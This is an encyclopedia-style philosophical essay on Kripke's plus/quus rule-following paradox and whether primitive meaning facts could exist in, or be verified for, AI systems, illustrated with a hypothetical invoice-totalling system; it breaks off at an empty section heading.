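# Primitive meaning facts in AI systems: whether they could exist and whether they could be verified

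## The addition problem and the primitive answer to it

A meaning fact is the fact that a speaker, thinker or system means one particular thing by an expression. For example, someone who uses the word "plus" ordinarily means addition by it, and nothing else. In the philosophy of language and mind, primitivists about meaning (also called non-reductionists) hold that meaning facts can't be explained by facts that leave meaning out, such as facts about what people say, what they would say if asked, or how their brains work. This is awkward for artificial intelligence, because engineers can observe only an AI system's behaviour and internal structure, and if primitivists are right, no amount of either can explain what the system means.

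Most of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, which drew a sceptical argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that Kripke neither vouched for the accuracy of his reading nor endorsed the views he developed. Many commentators rejected his reading of Wittgenstein but continued to work on the problem.

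### 68 + 57

Suppose that Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (Some such limit exists for everybody, since a person gets through finitely many sums in a lifetime; Kripke chose a low one to keep the example small.) Someone now asks Jones for 68 + 57. He works it out and answers 125. A sceptic, whom Kripke himself calls bizarre, tells Jones that he should have said 5. She has no quarrel with his arithmetic. Her suggestion is that in the past he used "plus" and "+" for a different function, which Kripke names quus and writes as ⊕:

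x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

So 2 ⊕ 2 is 4 and 56 ⊕ 56 is 112, as with addition, but 57 ⊕ 1 is 5, and so is 68 ⊕ 57. Every sum Jones has ever done comes out the same under both functions. If he has meant quus by "+" all along, and he wants to keep using "+" as he always has, then he ought to answer 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two kinds of correctness. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the arithmetical sum of 68 and 57. But whether "125" is the right reply to a question containing the sign "+" also depends on what the sign stands for when Jones uses it, which she disputes.

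The problem is general, and arithmetic only makes it easy to see. In a parallel case from Kripke, Jones might have used the word "table" to mean *tabair*. A tabair is any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair that is. Jones gave no thought to the Eiffel Tower when he learned the word, so his past use fits either reading. The problem also applies to thoughts. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that anything with content, whether spoken or thought, has conditions under which it is correct, so the sceptic can ask what gives a thought those conditions. In what follows, a quus-like function is any function that matches addition on every case within some range and differs from it outside that range.

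The sceptic grants Jones perfect recall of everything he ever did, said, pictured or felt, and then asks him to point to the item that makes it true that he meant plus. Her challenge is about whether such a fact exists, not about Jones's memory or how he can be sure. As Boghossian explains, a sceptic about knowledge holds that our faculties fall short of the facts, whereas Kripke's sceptic gives Jones access to all the facts and claims that the one he needs is not among them. If a complete inventory lacks that fact, the fact does not exist. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, reduces the argument to two premises: no facts about Jones determine that his "+" means addition rather than quus; and if no facts determine this, then it is not true that he means addition rather than quus.

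The sceptic asks about past meaning only because she has to take the present meaning of words for granted to state her challenge. But the challenge extends to present meaning too, as Wright (1984) explains in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*. Jones has perfect recall, so tomorrow he will know everything that is true of his mind and behaviour today. If tomorrow he can find nothing that makes it true that he meant addition today, then nothing makes it true today either.

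Not everyone accepts that knowledge is irrelevant to the argument. Verheggen's volume opens with a dispute between Alexander Miller, who treats the talk of justifying and remembering as a dramatic device, and Hannah Ginsborg, who thinks the argument starts from Jones's inability to know that "125" conforms to his earlier uses. The conclusion in her version is still that there is no such thing as meaning, so they disagree mainly about how the argument reaches it.

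Kripke makes two demands of any fact that Jones might offer in reply. The fact must determine that he meant addition rather than quus or any other rival. It must also show why he is justified in answering "125", so it must somehow contain directions for what to say in each new case. This second demand reflects the difference between someone who computes a value and someone who calls out numbers at random and happens to hit the right one. Philosophers disagree about what the second demand requires. Some think meanings must create real obligations, others think a speaker's grasp of a meaning must guide her use, and a few reject the demand. Hardly anyone rejects the first demand, which is enough on its own to raise the problem.

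### The candidates Kripke rejects

Past use can't settle what Jones meant, because it is finite, and a finite list of sums fits infinitely many functions. Jones may reply that he learned a procedure rather than a list. To add x and y, he counts out x marbles, counts out y more, pushes the heaps together and counts them all. The sceptic then asks what he meant by "count". Perhaps he meant *quount*, which agrees with counting for all the heaps he has met but differs for larger ones. Any further rule he uses to define "count" is open to the same question. Mental images don't settle the matter either. Wright points out that a remembered image of something green tells Jones no more about how to use "green" than a real green object would, so it only adds one more example to a set that was already too small.

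One objection is that addition is the simpler and more sensible hypothesis. Kripke answers that simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about what Jones meant, but it cannot supply the fact that would make one of them true. Wright replies that this assumes the sceptic's conclusion, because until the argument is over, nobody is entitled to suppose that there is no such fact for the evidence to bear on.

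Dispositions are the candidate with the most defenders. A disposition is what a person or system would do in given circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, and Jones was disposed to say "125" before anyone asked him, so dispositions seem to cover cases that never came up. Kripke has three objections to them. First, Jones's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that he would die before he had read them out, and a quus-like function that differs from addition only at those numbers fits everything he is disposed to do. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Smith regularly forgets to carry and gives 28 for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong, but if her dispositions fixed her meaning, she would mean some other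 function and get it right. Third, a disposition concerns what Jones *will* say, while what he means by "+" bears on what he *should* say.

Defenders of dispositional accounts have replies to all of this. One is that only dispositions in normal conditions count, when the speaker is sober, rested and clear-headed. Critics answer that a sober and rested Jones may still mean quus and keep slipping into addition, unless "normal" already includes his meaning addition. Verheggen says the issues are no more resolved now than when Kripke raised them. If a dispositional account worked, the main motive for primitivism would disappear, and we could find out what an AI system means by finding out what it would do, which is hard but is the kind of question testing is meant to answer.

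### "Simply a primitive state"

If Kripke is right about all these candidates, one can agree with the sceptic that Jones means nothing by "plus". Kripke thought this intolerable, and on Wittgenstein's behalf he offered a "sceptical solution" that keeps our talk of meaning but gives up the facts behind it. One can instead reply that the list of candidates was incomplete. On this reply, meaning addition by "plus" is "simply a primitive state", a state of its own kind and not a sensation, a disposition or anything made up of them. The reply rejects the first premise in Sider's layout, because it holds that a fact about Jones determines what his "+" means, namely the fact that he means addition by it.

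Kripke allowed that this answer might be irrefutable, but he called it desperate and raised two objections. First, the state is mysterious. Unlike a headache, it has no distinctive feel, yet Jones is supposed to know with fair certainty that he is in it. Second, it would have to be a finite state of a finite mind that still settles the right answer in infinitely many cases, nearly all of which Jones will never think about. Kripke could not see how any finite state could do this without being open to a quus-like interpretation.

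Boghossian regards this passage as the weakest point in the argument. The failure of the other candidates shows at most that meaning does not reduce to anything else. To conclude that nobody means anything, the sceptic must also show either that only natural properties are real or that something is wrong with an irreducible property. On Boghossian's reading, Kripke expresses puzzlement but shows neither. Boghossian is himself sympathetic to primitivism, though he applies it to the content of thoughts and finds it implausible that there is a separate primitive state for each word of a public language.

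Wright observes that both features Kripke found so strange belong to the ordinary idea of an intention. Suppose a landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on her land. Her intention covers any number of trespassers she has never pictured, much as a general statement of the form "every F is G" has a consequence for each F. She also knows what she intends without inferring it from the thoughts she had at the time. If anything, she recognises those thoughts as expressing the intention because she already knows what it is. So when the sceptic demands a fact, Jones can reply that he remembers what he intended by "plus". Wright does not defend primitivism in his paper, and he concedes that the ordinary notion of intention might turn out to be incoherent. He claims only that the sceptic has given no reason to think so.

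The puzzle about finite states may also be less severe than it looks. In *Kripkenstein's Monster*, which aims to diagnose the paradox rather than defend the primitive answer, Lawson (2025) argues that Jones does not need an infinite object in his head, only the capacity to carry on a process that delivers each answer when the case arises. This addresses the problem of size, but size was only part of the difficulty. Kripke remarked in a footnote that even an infinite addition table in the mind would be open to a deviant reading, and the sceptic can likewise ask whether Jones's process is counting or quounting. A primitivist answers that it is counting, and that no further fact makes it so.

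These replies keep the primitive answer viable without making it more informative. They also help Jones more than anyone else, because he can answer the sceptic by recalling what he meant, while a bystander can rely only on what Jones said and did.

### The invoice system

Everyone has to judge what an AI system means from the outside. Suppose a company instructs a system to report the total of each invoice. Before deploying it, engineers test it on many thousands of invoices, none for more than $10,000, and every figure it reports equals the sum of the lines. The system may have taken "total" to mean the sum of the lines. It may also have taken the word in a quus-like way, to mean the sum of the lines when that sum is at most $10,000, and $5 otherwise. The tests can't distinguish these interpretations because both give the same result for every invoice tested. Testing larger invoices would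 rule out this quus-like interpretation, but not others that depart from the sum only at still larger amounts. Less contrived interpretations could pass too, such as a function that ignores every line after the thousandth, if no test invoice was that long.

Now an invoice for $12,400 arrives. If the system reports $5, it may have meant the total and malfunctioned, as Smith does when she forgets to carry, or it may have meant the other function and applied it correctly. If it reports $12,400, it may have understood the instruction, or it may have meant the other function and made a mistake. The company is sure that $5 is wrong, because what the company means by "total" settles which answers its instruction calls for, but that doesn't settle what the system means, if it means anything.

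The company's instruction is a *specification*, meaning an instruction or description of what an AI system is supposed to do. Like the rule for addition, a specification covers cases that nobody considered when writing it. To grasp a specification is to mean by its words what its author means by them, so that the same answers count as correct for every invoice, including those that never appear in a test. Wright distinguishes between suiting one's behaviour to a rule and behaving in a way that merely happens to fit it, and a system could do only the second while matching the specification on every invoice it ever sees. A longer specification does not solve this problem. The company may add that "total" means the sum of all the lines, however large, but the system then has to take "sum", "all" and "however large" in the intended way, so the company has the same problem Jones had with his marbles.

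Primitivism therefore leaves two questions about the invoice system. The first is whether such a system could have a meaning fact of its own, so that there is a truth about whether it means the total or something quus-like. The second is whether anyone could find out that the system had understood the instruction as the company intended. The second question arises only if the answer to the first is yes. Even then it remains open, because primitivists deny that a complete record of the system's behaviour, dispositions and internal structure would amount to the fact the company wants to know.

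## What it means to call a meaning fact primitive

Suppose the company installs a second copy of its invoice system. Both copies run the same program on the same kind of hardware, went through the same training and receive the same instruction, so they report the same figure for any invoice. Primitivists agree that nothing else explains meaning facts, but they disagree about whether one copy could mean the sum of the lines by "total" while the other means something quus-like. They disagree because philosophers use "primitive" for at least four different claims.

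Philosophers usually put the question in terms of supervenience. One kind of fact supervenes on another when the first can't differ unless the second does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a forgery that reproduces a painting particle for particle must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because the arrangement can't change unless the particles do. Other facts depend on more than the object itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the shapes on a dollar bill supervene on the ink, but whether it is a real dollar depends on who printed it and where. Meaning may also depend on such outside facts, since many philosophers think that what "water" means depends partly on which liquid the speakers have around them. A fair test therefore has to match the surroundings and history of the two copies as well as their parts. Philosophers do this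 by imagining a second possible world (a complete way things could have been) that matches ours in every respect that doesn't already involve meaning. They then ask whether the copy there must mean what the copy here means.

The weakest claim is that nobody can define "means addition by 'plus'" in words that leave meaning out. This claim is about the concept of meaning, and nothing follows from it about whether the two copies can differ in what they mean. Water is H2O, although nobody can work that out from the concept of water alone, and two samples with the same molecules can't differ in whether they are water. Meaning might likewise be a physical or dispositional property that science has to discover. Someone can accept this *conceptual* claim without holding that meaning facts themselves are irreducible, so it falls short of primitivism as defined here.

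*Supervenient* primitivism holds that the property of meaning addition is not identical to any physical or dispositional property, but that the non-semantic facts (those that don't already involve meaning) together settle what everyone means. The two copies must then mean the same thing, in this world or any other.

A *lawful* primitivist thinks that the same physical facts could have gone with different meanings, but that the laws of our world connect physical facts to meanings, much as some dualists think that laws connect brain states to conscious experience. Physical duplicates in our world therefore mean the same thing, but a duplicate in a world with different laws might mean something quus-like, or nothing at all.

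On the *free-floating* version, there is neither a necessary connection nor a law. Only this version allows identical copies in the same office to differ in meaning. One could mean the sum while the other means a quus-like function, and nothing would account for the difference.

### Soames on "determined"

The philosopher Scott Soames argued in a 1997 article that Kripke's sceptic conflates two of these claims. Boghossian (2015) sets out the objection in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* On Soames's reconstruction, the sceptic says that if Jones meant addition, then either non-intentional facts (facts that don't involve meaning or content) determined this, or it was a primitive fact. The sceptic argues that neither is true, so Jones didn't mean addition, and by the same reasoning nobody has ever meant anything.

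What "primitive" means here depends on what "determined" means. On one reading, the non-intentional facts determine what Jones meant if someone who knew them all could work it out by reasoning alone, or *a priori*. Soames grants that Kripke gave good grounds for thinking that the non-intentional facts don't determine meaning in this sense. But on this reading a "primitive" meaning fact is only one that resists definition, and Kripke gave no reason to think that there are no such facts.

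On the weaker reading, "determined" means only that the non-intentional facts could not have been the same while the meaning was different, whether or not anyone could work out the connection. A primitive fact would then have to vary independently of everything else, so it looks plausible that meaning is not primitive. But Kripke gave no reason to deny that non-intentional facts determine meaning in this way, through a connection we might discover only by investigation (*a posteriori*). Neither reading supports both premises, so the argument fails.

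Soames therefore grants the conceptual claim but still expects meaning to supervene on non-intentional facts. He allows that his dispositions alone may not fix what he means. But he can't see what could persuade him that he never meant addition, or that the non-intentional facts about him fail to settle that he did.

### Irreducible, but not beyond discussion

Other philosophers also think that the facts are irreducible, but say little or nothing about duplicates. Barry Stroud and John McDowell believe that the sceptic's demand for a fact is confused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following, Stroud objects to explaining meaning "from outside". To satisfy the sceptic, we would need facts that we could recognise without already having a language, and rules for what those facts made it correct to say. Stroud argues that no facts or rules could do this and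 that looking for them starts a regress. McDowell traces the paradox to the assumption that whatever Jones has in mind needs interpreting before it can make "125" right and "5" wrong. Each interpretation would then need another, but the paradox doesn't arise if we drop the assumption.

The encyclopedia replies that even if Jones doesn't interpret anything, we can still ask what makes "125" the correct answer for his "+". McDowell can say that this question repeats the old confusion. That is a fair answer for Jones, because everyone already treats him as a speaker. It is less helpful for the invoice system, because we don't know whether there is any meaning to take for granted.

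McDowell comes closest to discussing duplicates when he separates two levels at which we can describe speech. We can describe a speaker as saying that the post-box is red or, at a lower level, as making certain sounds. If behaviour at the lower level became disorderly enough, we could no longer say that anyone was following rules, but no description at that level captures what people mean. McDowell allows that meaning might supervene on the lower level in some acceptable sense, but he is suspicious of the idea because he takes it to tie what a speaker means now to what she does later. If a friend starts using "red" bizarrely next year, it would follow that nobody understands her today, even though she may only have changed what she means by then.

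Child (2019), in *Meaning, Use, and Supervenience*, answers that the relevant facts include how she is disposed to use the word now. He asks us to imagine two people, Able and Unable, who see the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. Each says "Now I can go on", and each then fails to write anything. Able was ready to continue with 41, 55 and 71 when she spoke, while Unable only thought she was. Their behaviour is the same, but their dispositions differ, and so does their understanding. Child concludes that meaning is irreducible but supervenes on the non-semantic facts, including dispositions, the community's use of words and the physical environment. He claims only that the semantic facts about a person, taken as a whole, can't vary unless the non-semantic facts do, and he doesn't try to pair single meanings with single dispositions.

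Child's version, however, is weaker than it looks. Following a remark of Wittgenstein's, he allows that Able and Unable might have identical brains, with nothing physical to explain why only one is disposed to continue the series. So on his view two physically identical systems could in principle mean different things, but only if they also differed in what they would do. He agrees that we naturally expect a physical difference behind any such difference in behaviour, and nobody doubts that there would be one if two copies of a computer program behaved differently in the same circumstances.

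Child also denies that a primitivist can only repeat that "red" means red. He discusses Wittgenstein's example of a chimpanzee that scratches a figure in the earth, after which another scratches a row of the same figures. If this happens only once, the first chimpanzee hasn't given a rule and the second hasn't followed one. If there is also teaching, imitation, success and failure, and reward and punishment, we would probably say that the first gave a rule and the second followed it. We learn from this what has to surround an action for it to count as following a rule, but we don't get a definition, because treating an attempt as a failure already means treating it as incorrect. Regular behaviour matters too. People who have learned to multiply will predictably say "625" when asked for 25 × 25, and a group that didn't agree in this way would not be multiplying.

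Verheggen goes further and argues for a necessary condition. Drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, she holds that nobody can have a language or thoughts without having interacted, through language, with another individual and with features of a world they share. A speaker has to be aware that she could be mistaken, she argues, and only such interactions can make her aware of it. The interactions already involve meaning, so the condition doesn't reduce meaning to anything else. But it does affect the test, because it implies that an exact replica of a speaker, assembled by a freak accident, would mean nothing by its first words, having never talked to anyone. That is consistent with supervenience, since the speaker and the replica have different histories, just as a real dollar and a perfect counterfeit do.

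In Hannah Ginsborg's account of "primitive normativity", a speaker's sense that a response is appropriate is primitive and needs no prior grasp of a rule. Ginsborg uses this sense, together with dispositions, to explain meaning, so despite the similar name, her account does not treat meaning itself as primitive.

### Boghossian's finitude argument

Boghossian agrees with Soames that Kripke failed to distinguish kinds of determination, but he thinks part of Kripke's case can be rebuilt. The rebuilt argument supports the more modest conclusion that if natural facts alone fix what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. By natural facts he means physical and functional facts that don't already involve meaning. Someone who accepts this conclusion can still believe in determinate meaning, but only by denying that natural facts alone fix it.

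The argument builds on Kripke's first objection to dispositional accounts, that some numbers are too long for Jones to take in before he dies. Boghossian calls these numbers inaccessible. Exponents give short names to very large numbers, but there is still a largest number that anyone can compute using them. A speaker also has to introduce exponents by definition, using words that already have a meaning. Infinitely many quus-like functions differ from addition only at inaccessible numbers, and all are legitimate mathematical functions. Where one of these functions and addition give different answers, the correct answer depends on which function Jones means. But he isn't disposed to give either answer, so his dispositions can't make it the case that he means addition.

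Simon Blackburn objected that even a wine glass has infinitely many dispositions, since it is disposed to break when struck at any of infinitely many angles. Boghossian agrees that finite things can have infinite dispositions. But the glass would break in each of those cases, whereas Jones would not answer in the cases he cannot grasp. C. B. Martin and John Heil argued that a disposition can be present even when something stops it from showing, as when packing protects a fragile glass. Boghossian replies that the packing is outside the glass, while the limits on what Jones can grasp are part of his own mind.

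One might also say that Jones would give the sum if he had a much larger brain and a much longer life. Boghossian answers that this describes someone else's dispositions. A Volkswagen Golf isn't disposed to overtake a Bentley just because it would if it had the power of a Ferrari.

A more promising reply separates the part of Jones's mind that holds the procedure for adding from the memory that limits how far he can take it. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, similarly keeps its table of rules apart from its tape. Jones would then be ready to treat all numbers alike, including those he can't take in. Boghossian finds the idea appealing for arithmetic, but he thinks the sceptic can ask her question again about the part that holds the procedure, because that part will also break down eventually, and what it does before then fits more than one rule. He says the same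 about ordinary computers.

Boghossian then looks for other natural facts that might help. Jones is disposed to check and correct his work, but only for numbers he is also disposed to add. Mathematical experts can't help him, because they are finite too. Evolution is unlikely to have favoured one answer over another for numbers that no creature like us can grasp. David Lewis suggested that words refer by default to the more natural candidate, which would make "plus" refer to addition. But Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. The problem may also extend beyond arithmetic, because there are finitely many dogs, but "dog" applies to every possible dog and to nothing else.

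Kripke's point about mistakes is an argument against identifying meaning with a disposition, but not against supervenience. A creature that adds best in noise and harsh light can mean addition just as we do, so meaning addition can't be identical to any single disposition. This is compatible with supervenience, which requires only that each creature's dispositions settle what that creature means. The finitude argument threatens supervenience too, because Boghossian concludes that the natural facts, however one combines them, aren't enough to settle what someone means. If Jones does mean addition and nothing else, some further fact must make it so.

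One can reply that this tacitly demands an explanation. Dispositions may fix meaning without anyone being able to say how, since explanations have to end somewhere, and they may end in a brute link between certain dispositions and addition. Boghossian, who credits Paul Horwich with an argument of this kind, concedes that explanations could end there, but he thinks that some claims about what fixes what are implausible on their face. He borrows Stephen Schiffer's case of a photographer who says "Stand over there!" It is hard to believe that her words picked out a perfectly sharp boundary, because nothing about her could have fixed one. The case shows that a brute link can be hard to accept. But most of us would readily say that the photographer had no exact boundary in mind, while very few would say that it is indeterminate whether Jones means addition. Someone who is sure that Jones means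 addition may prefer to accept the brute link rather than give up supervenience.

### Why plus and not quus?

Boghossian gives a second argument for this point. Suppose that meaning supervenes on dispositions, and that Jones, whose answers match addition for every accessible number, determinately means addition. Then anyone with the same dispositions also means addition. If Quentin means one of the quus-like functions by an undefined "+", his dispositions must differ from Jones's, and because he is just as finite, they must differ over accessible numbers. But the function he means agrees with addition for those numbers, so he can mean it only if he is disposed to get its values wrong, which is absurd. It follows that no human being could mean such a function by an undefined word. Yet Jones's dispositions fit those functions as well as they fit addition, so it is hard to see why he would have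 to mean addition.

This works well against a theory based only on answers to sums. Child's kind of supervenience includes much more. Quentin could give all of Jones's answers and still differ from him in other ways, for instance by agreeing when someone says that extremely large sums always come to 5. Boghossian can reply that the words of that statement need a meaning as well, and that he has already considered the other natural facts. But he deals with them quickly, and mostly says that he can't see how brain states and causal history would help. He has a strong case that dispositions to add don't fix what Jones means. His account also makes it plausible that no natural facts of any kind fix it, but he has not shown this.

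A lawful primitivist can answer Boghossian's question without making quus impossible to mean. In our world, a law connects dispositions like Jones's with meaning addition, but thinkers in worlds with other laws could mean quus. The law remains unexplained, as do the basic laws of physics.

Boghossian explains in his earlier survey that philosophers disagree about whether words get their meaning from the thoughts of their users or thoughts get their content from language. His own primitivism is about the content of thoughts, not the words of a public language. For him, then, the first question about the two copies is whether they have thoughts, and the second is what "total" means in their reports.

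### Denying supervenience outright

Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor explicitly reject supervenience in their 2012 paper "Semantic Sovereignty". As Child reports, they recommend what they call a neglected response to Kripke: if the facts about how people use words don't settle what those words mean, we should conclude that semantic facts are a fundamental part of reality, not that there are none. They name Boghossian as a rare exception to this neglect. They also offer a series of counterexamples to supervenience, which most of the published criticism addresses.

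In one of them, a world matches ours in every non-semantic respect, except that it also contains ghosts whose only properties of interest are their beliefs and desires. The two worlds therefore differ only semantically. Child replies that to suppose such ghosts are possible is to suppose that supervenience is false. Gasparri (2021) makes the same complaint in *Semantic Supervenience*, saying that anyone could "refute" physicalism by imagining a duplicate of our world in which his kitchen sink is perpetually blissful.

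In another example, "cat" refers to cats in two worlds, but nobody in either has ever said it aloud. The worlds are identical except that in one of them, saying "cat" to refer to cats would turn the listener into a unicorn. Child accepts that this is possible but points out that the *sound* would then have different effects in the two worlds, which is a non-semantic difference. Gasparri adds that a power to transform things is not part of what a word means.

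The remaining example assumes that each thing has a haecceity, the property of being that very individual. Suppose that a duplicate of our world contains someone exactly like Jack who is not Jack. The name "Jack" then refers to different people in the two worlds. Hattiangadi (2017) similarly concludes that supervenience is false if there are haecceities and we count only qualitative properties (such as mass and height) among the non-semantic facts. Gasparri answers that if a haecceity can change what a name refers to, it belongs among the facts on which meaning supervenes. Either way, examples of this kind work for names of individuals, but they give no reason to think that one copy of the invoice system could mean the sum while the other means something quus-like.

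The counterexamples are therefore weaker support for sovereignty than the finitude argument, which doesn't depend on ghosts or magic. Gasparri also objects that denying supervenience undermines our confidence about what our words mean. If all speakers of English met and voted to swap the meanings of "wombat" and "platypus", they would surely succeed. But if meaning doesn't supervene, there are perfect duplicates of their world in which the vote changes nothing, and he asks how they could be confident that theirs isn't one of them. He also imagines Zenglish, a language whose speakers do and say exactly what speakers of English do, although none of their words means anything. A perfect reasoner who knew every non-semantic fact couldn't tell which language people were speaking. Children learn what words mean by observing non-semantic facts, so we couldn't be sure that our own language isn't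 Zenglish.

Laws seem to solve this problem, since a law could guarantee that votes and lessons have their usual effects on meaning. Gasparri replies that duplicate worlds share their laws, so the problem returns. That is true of laws that don't involve meaning, such as those of physics. But a law that connects dispositions with meanings does involve meaning, so the duplicates need not share it. Two worlds that share this law and all the physical facts will also share the facts about what people mean. Lawful primitivists can therefore say that the vote succeeds and that we speak English, but they still have to explain how anyone could find out which connecting laws hold.

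Free-floating primitivism has no such reply, and none of these philosophers defends it. Kearns and Magidor come closest because they deny supervenience, but one can deny supervenience and still accept connecting laws. Boghossian argues that natural facts are not enough to fix what Jones means, which does not imply that they are irrelevant to what he means.

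## Original and derived meaning in machines

The word "total" at the foot of an invoice means the sum of the amounts above it because people use the word that way. Philosophers call such meaning *derived*, because a designer, user or interpreter gives it to the thing that has it. *Original* meaning is meaning that a thinker or system has without getting it from anyone else's intentions or interpretation. If Jones has addition in mind when he works out 68 + 57, his meaning is original because it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting him.

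Most people would say that a pocket calculator computes addition. If that is true regardless of what anyone intends, then a finite physical object can by itself determine that its function is addition rather than quus, and Jones's brain could do the same. That would answer the sceptic without primitive meaning facts.

### Kripke on machines that break

In his 1982 book, Kripke argues that pointing to a machine that computes the function someone means by "+" does not answer the sceptic. The machine, like a person, is finite, so some quus-like function also fits everything it will ever do. If a wire melts or a gear slips, the machine may answer 5 to 68 + 57, and its owner will call this a malfunction. He can do so only because he already takes it to be an adding machine; if it computes quus, 5 is the right answer and the machine is working properly.

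Kripke concludes that what counts as a malfunction depends on the program the designer intended, not on the machine alone. In a passage Boghossian quotes, Kripke says a programmer might plan to make use of a melting wire, so that a machine "that is 'malfunctioning' for me is behaving perfectly for him". Asking the programmer what he intended doesn't answer the sceptic, because she can also ask what he meant by the words of his program.

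Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out a fuller version from a 1984 lecture in which Kripke spoke for himself rather than for Wittgenstein. His target was functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, like the steps of a program, whatever they are made of. On Kripke's analysis, "malfunctioning" describes a relation between an object and a program, rather than a physical property as "cracked" does. An engineer can find out by physical means whether a device malfunctions when we regard it as running a program for multiplication, or one for *nultiplication*, the quus-like counterpart of multiplication. But no physical measurement will show her which program to judge it by. Burgess explains that we seldom notice this because our computers come from people whose purposes we know. If a machine fell from the sky, we would have to guess which program it was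 meant to run, and the brain is in much the same position, since no human being designed it.

The answer that the machine *would* have output 125 if it hadn't broken down assumes that an unbroken machine of this kind adds, which is the point in dispute. Feser (2012) explains this in *Kripke contra computationalism*, summarising Buechner. The answer fails for a reason similar to Kripke's case against dispositions, and Buechner (2012), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, treats Kripke's argument about machines as a corollary of that case.

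### Stabler's wire

Edward Stabler, a computer scientist who heard one of Kripke's talks, responds in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) by defending the standard account of how physical systems compute definite functions. The account requires a way of reading the system's input states as arguments of the function and its output states as values. The laws of physics must then guarantee that every input would lead to the output that stands for the right value if the system stayed in normal working conditions for long enough. The machine doesn't have to last forever, because the requirement concerns what would happen if it kept working.

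His example is a single wire that joins an input point to an output point. At each end, a run of i electrical pulses stands for the number i. Three pulses go in and three come out, so the wire takes 3 to 3, and as long as it keeps conducting it takes every other number to itself as well. It seems to compute the identity function:

I(x) = x, for every natural number x

Real wires fail, however. Suppose that this one stops conducting after the fifty-seventh pulse. Its behaviour then also fits a function that Boghossian calls Bent:

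Bent(x) = x, if x is less than 58
Bent(x) = 0, otherwise

(Strictly, a wire that broke partway through a run of 58 would already have let 57 pulses through. To keep the example tidy, imagine that nothing at all comes out when the run is longer than 57.)

Stabler thinks physical facts determine which of the two functions the wire computes. The wire is a conductor, and if it had kept conducting, it would have passed 58 pulses as readily as three. Stabler concludes that its lack of output at 58 is a breakdown and that it computes the identity function.

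Boghossian accepts the physics but asks why continuing to conduct should count as the wire's normal condition. We could instead define the normal condition as conducting for 57 pulses and being disconnected after that. A wire in that condition is certain to give 0 for 58. By this standard it computes Bent, so 0 is the correct output and continuing to conduct would be a malfunction. Physics settles what the wire does under each condition, but not which condition is normal. Stabler remarks that people can usually see which background condition is intended. Boghossian takes this as agreement with Kripke, because it again relies on the designer's intentions.

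He concludes that a machine determinately computes addition only relative to its designer's intentions and choice of normal conditions. The machine's function is derived, so it can't explain how Jones means addition. If Jones's brain needed normal conditions of the same sort, someone would have to choose them, and that choice would be an intention whose content would also have to be determined.

The bent condition, "intact up to the fifty-seventh pulse," is more contrived than simply being intact, but it doesn't follow that the wire is *supposed* to stay intact. Boghossian's objection to Lewis's appeal to naturalness has less force here, since the choice is between two physical conditions, and Burgess admits that he can answer Lewis's followers only with an incredulous stare. But a fuse is also a piece of wire, and it has done its job when it melts under a heavy current, even though staying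 intact may be the more natural condition for a piece of metal.

Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, traces the problem to the word "normal". It can mean behaving as the laws of physics lead us to expect, but a broken wire does that too. It can also mean giving the correct values of the function, but then we need to know the function first. He imagines taking a wire that fails after ten pulses to a planet where people treat a function like Bent as the ordinary one. The wire would be physically unchanged, but they would call it an excellent device, while we would call it a very limited one.

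Physical duplicates can therefore differ in derived meaning. If one office uses "total" for the amount before tax and another uses it for the amount after tax, the same figure from two identical invoice systems can mean different things in the two offices. This does not support free-floating primitivism, because the difference comes from how people in each office use the word.

### A network that nobody programmed

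Kripke's designer has a program in mind for the machine to run, but modern AI systems are usually trained. Engineers write the code for a neural network, which is a large web of simple calculations governed by numbers called parameters. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the network's score on many examples. The formula for the score is called the training objective. If the invoice system was trained this way, nobody wrote code telling it to add up invoices.

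At one level, the system still has a program in Kripke's sense. Engineers wrote the code that multiplies and sums the numbers in the network, and a damaged chip that gets one of those products wrong malfunctions by their standard. But if every chip works and the system reports $5 for the $12,400 invoice, it has executed the code correctly. To call the $5 a mistake, we have to judge the system by its purpose, which more than one party helps determine.

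The developer that trained the network may have had no view about invoices. It may just have wanted a system that does what its customers ask, which for this company means adding up the lines. But the developer's purpose can also conflict with the company's. Suppose the developer trained the system to leave out any line that looks fraudulent, and the company wants every line counted. A report that omits such a line is then right by the developer's standard and wrong by the company's.

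In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) extends Kripke's argument to ordinary computers. He asks which user gets to stipulate what a machine computes, and what competence that user needs, but leaves both questions open. Perhaps they don't need a general answer. Ramos-Díaz describes two designers who judge the same device by different functions, one finding it deficient and the other adequate, and he sees no physical fact that could make either wrong. Similarly, the invoice report can mean one thing for the developer and another for the company. They may need a contract to decide whose meaning prevails, but neither has discovered what the system itself means.

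Although the training objective shaped the parameters, a score on its examples leaves the same gap as the company's tests, because a network that computes a quus-like function can score as well as one that adds. Feser reports that Buechner makes a parallel point about evolution, that for any program natural selection might have put into us, there is another with equal survival value. Training may well favour the simpler function, and knowing this helps engineers predict what the network will do with a large invoice, but being favoured doesn't make that function the one the network is supposed to compute.

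If the real objective was to report the total and the examples only illustrated it, somebody must have meant the total by that objective. The explanation then depends again on the people who chose it.

### Names in a chatbot's answers

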